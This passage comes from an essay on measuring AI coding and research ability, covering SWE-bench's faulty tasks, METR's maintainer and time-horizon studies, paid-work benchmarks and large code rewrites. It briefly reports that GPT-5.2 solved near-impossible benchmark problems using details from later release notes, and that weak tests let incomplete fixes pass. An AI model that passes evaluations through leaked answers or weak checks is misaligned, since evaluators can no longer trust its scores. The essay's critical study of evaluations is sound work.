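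In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen the problems, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%. That month OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. About 59% of them had serious faults. In one, the tests require a function name that does not appear in the issue, so many correct fixes fail. The audit found about 82 faulty problems in all, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model working only from the issues would therefore struggle to score much above 84%.

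Some models had information that the issues didn't contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

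The faults make the scores unreliable, but they hardly affect the single-task claim. Before language models, researchers built bug-fixing programs from hand-written rules and search, but these could repair only narrow kinds of bug, and no hand-coded system is competing on SWE-bench.

### Would the project accept the patch?

METR (2026) tested whether patches that pass SWE-bench's tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 issues, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually adopted, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%.

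On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They objected to some patches for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and to others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue.

These were first drafts, which a human developer would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. So the study is weak evidence about the limits of today's models, but it shows how far an automatic score can overstate useful work.

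### Do the tools make programmers faster?

METR's best-known experiment, from early 2025, directly measured how AI tools affected programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, though the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. They had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. At the time, the best models could resolve about half of the issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

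Those tools are now very old, and the experiment has been hard to repeat. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with some of the same developers and many new ones. The returning group took about 18% less time with AI and the new group about 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because the study was most likely to miss the tasks where AI helped most. Many developers would not submit tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

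### Measuring tasks by length

METR also measures how hard a task a model can do by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. If a task takes a person time *t*, METR predicts that the model succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much sooner than people do.

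The first five horizons below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
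| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

According to Faisal, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The individual time horizons are rough, but the trend is steadier. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although some assumptions changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

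Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard for software anyone depends on.

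As METR points out, its tasks are also tidier than a programmer's job. They are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and need no knowledge of a firm's existing code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's tasks with records from inside AI companies. Agents could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. A common way of extrapolating METR's results gives 33 times the OpenAI figure.

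Some of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each task. An expert who already knew the code might finish up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of at least three is a fair estimate of the effect of messiness.

Requiring 80% success rather than 50% also shortens the horizon a great deal. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The gap is large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

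OpenAI's agents have improved quickly on this work. In March the two success rates were 23% and 13%. By the same formula, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate doubled every three to five months, which is close to METR's trend. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success from June to October. Both results can be true if agents are taking on longer tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

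### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. Judges see the client's instructions, the work the client accepted and the AI's version, and decide whether the client would probably have accepted the AI's version instead. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

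Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, said on an Epoch AI podcast in 2026 that models were still not close to doing these projects. One of the index's creators had described asking a model to draw the Superman logo in a drawing program and getting an unrecognisable blob. More capable models have come out since.

People also grade OpenAI's office-work benchmark, GDPval, yet Burnham described it as nearly solved, so the lack of an automatic score can't by itself explain the index's low results. GDPval tasks come with all the documents and usually require producing another document, while most of the freelance projects require producing images, video or other media. Most errors on Humanity's First Exam also came from visual perception, and the low results on the freelance projects may reflect the same weakness more than a lack of judgement.

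### Three large jobs in 2026

Agents have done some of their most impressive work on jobs far longer than any in METR's original tests. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. Jarred Sumner, its creator, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

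GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

In both jobs, the old program already did what the new one had to do, so the new one could be checked against it. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they could run on the new version without translation. Nobody had to decide what the software was for or persuade a customer that it was the right product.

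MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, isolates this kind of work. An agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Tom Adamczewski, one of its developers, said on the same podcast that agents had rebuilt a 16,000-line program, which he guessed would take an engineer several weeks. They had made progress on programs of about 100,000 lines but had not finished them.

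The third job was to prove things about existing software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this with the 20 person-years that experts needed to verify one operating system kernel, seL4. As with mathematical proofs in Lean, a program checks whether each step is valid, but someone has to choose what to prove. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, though the library might still do the wrong thing without crashing.

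Companies that sell AI reported two of these jobs, and a company that sells an AI coding tool carried out the third. Outsiders have sometimes doubted such reports. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did so in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, which argues for independent evaluation. Finished open-source programs are easier to trust than a demonstration, because anyone can run them.

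### When a learned system writes the rules

Explicit code has lasting advantages. It takes little compute to run, it gives the same answer every time, and people can inspect it. A firm would rather have an agent write a payroll program once than work out every payslip afresh. Firms may therefore run on explicit code indefinitely, whether or not learning is the route to general AI, so the amount of explicit code in use is almost no evidence either way.

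The same observation would have meant more in 1985, when only people could write the rules. If an agent had been able to read DEC's product specifications and keep XCON's rules up to date, XCON would still have configured computers using a list of if-then rules. But its knowledge would have come from a learned system, and a shortage of human labour would no longer have held back expert systems.

This removes part of Hanson's case. His pipe argument compared deep learning with simpler ways of making predictions, and evidence from firms is still useful for that comparison. But a firm's preference for ordinary software over neural networks no longer counts against machine learning once a neural network can write that software.

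Marcus also credits symbolic tools with much of the recent progress in coding. Coding agents do depend on compilers and tests that people wrote, but programmers had those for decades, and the learned part is what changed. Before that, no program built from hand-written rules could take a bug report for a large project and fix the bug.

### Hanson's prediction about code written by code

Hanson made a prediction about such software in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a post on Overcoming Bias that treats the structure of the human brain as a kind of code. Evolution had little room to add more brain, so it had to keep finding better ways to organise and share what was already there. The resulting code is well integrated but tangled. Human programmers have plenty of memory, so they can start from a blank screen and write new code with few connections to the rest. This makes their code modular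 but less well organised. It also "rots", meaning that each change makes the next one harder, until someone has to rewrite it.

Hanson predicted that code written by software would be even more modular, less well organised and quicker to rot than code written by people. Its author would be less integrated than a brain, and could write so fast that adding new code would be even more tempting. His example was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. When the programmer's code changes, people run the compiler again and discard the old output instead of editing it.

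The first reason applies poorly to a language model, because the model is a dense network that learned its abilities together, much more like Hanson's description of a brain than like a compiler. The second reason applies fully, because an agent can produce thousands of lines of code in minutes.

The evidence mostly supports the prediction that the code would be less well organised. GitClear, a company that sells code analysis, examined 211 million changed lines in 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of changes that moved existing code, a sign of reorganising it, fell from about 25% to under 10%, while the share of copied lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. GitClear could not tell which lines AI had written, so the timing only suggests that AI was the cause. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon study, made a better comparison by matching about 800 open-source projects that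 adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. Output jumped for about two months and then fell back, but the code stayed about 41% more complex and produced 30% more warnings from automatic quality checks.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests more directly whether code quality declines over time. Agents write a program, then repeatedly extend their own code as the requirements change. In 80% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Human-written projects that the researchers followed over time showed no such decline.

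Those overgrown functions count against the prediction of more modular code, since a modular program would have split the work among small, separate parts. Copying supports the prediction, because two copies of a function can change independently, which is modular in Hanson's sense, though a bug then needs fixing twice. Neither study measured how much the parts depend on each other, so this part of the prediction is still untested.

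Hanson was therefore largely right about organisation and decay, at least for the models of 2025 and early 2026. But code quality is improving. In METR's study of maintainers, the main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that fewer patches failed solely because of code quality. Decay also matters less as rewriting takes less work. If an agent can replace a large program in weeks, a firm can regenerate its code instead of maintaining it, as people do with a compiler's output, provided its tests are good enough to check the replacement.

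### Checkable and open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. The gap they describe matters for the extrapolation argument because most of machine learning's famous successes are on tasks where a computer can check the results.

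METR's November update supports them. Its new tasks included designing evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

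But within OpenAI, how easily a task can be checked does not predict very well whether agents succeed at it. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did better at explaining than at building software, even though no program can score how clear an explanation is. The infrastructure tasks may simply have been longer, which could explain their lower success rate.

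Agents can also do badly on work that can be checked precisely. METR had six models try to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, which is scored by training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each could spend up to $10,000 a run. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Human contributors' improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1%, so people would have achieved more with the full budget. The agents lacked new ideas even with a precise score, though they started from the project's 78th record, so people had probably used up the easier ideas already.

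Firms still value agents. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, and said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep them for three months. These researchers work for a company that sells agents, but they also know the agents' failures well. Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this judgment. Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

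There is good evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work, but less evidence that it is growing. In METR's study of maintainers, their acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only the models that led when they were released. Naam's figures for 80% success suggest that the gap is widening, while OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks suggest that performance on real work is keeping pace with the benchmarks. METR's tests of judgement are too new to show a trend.
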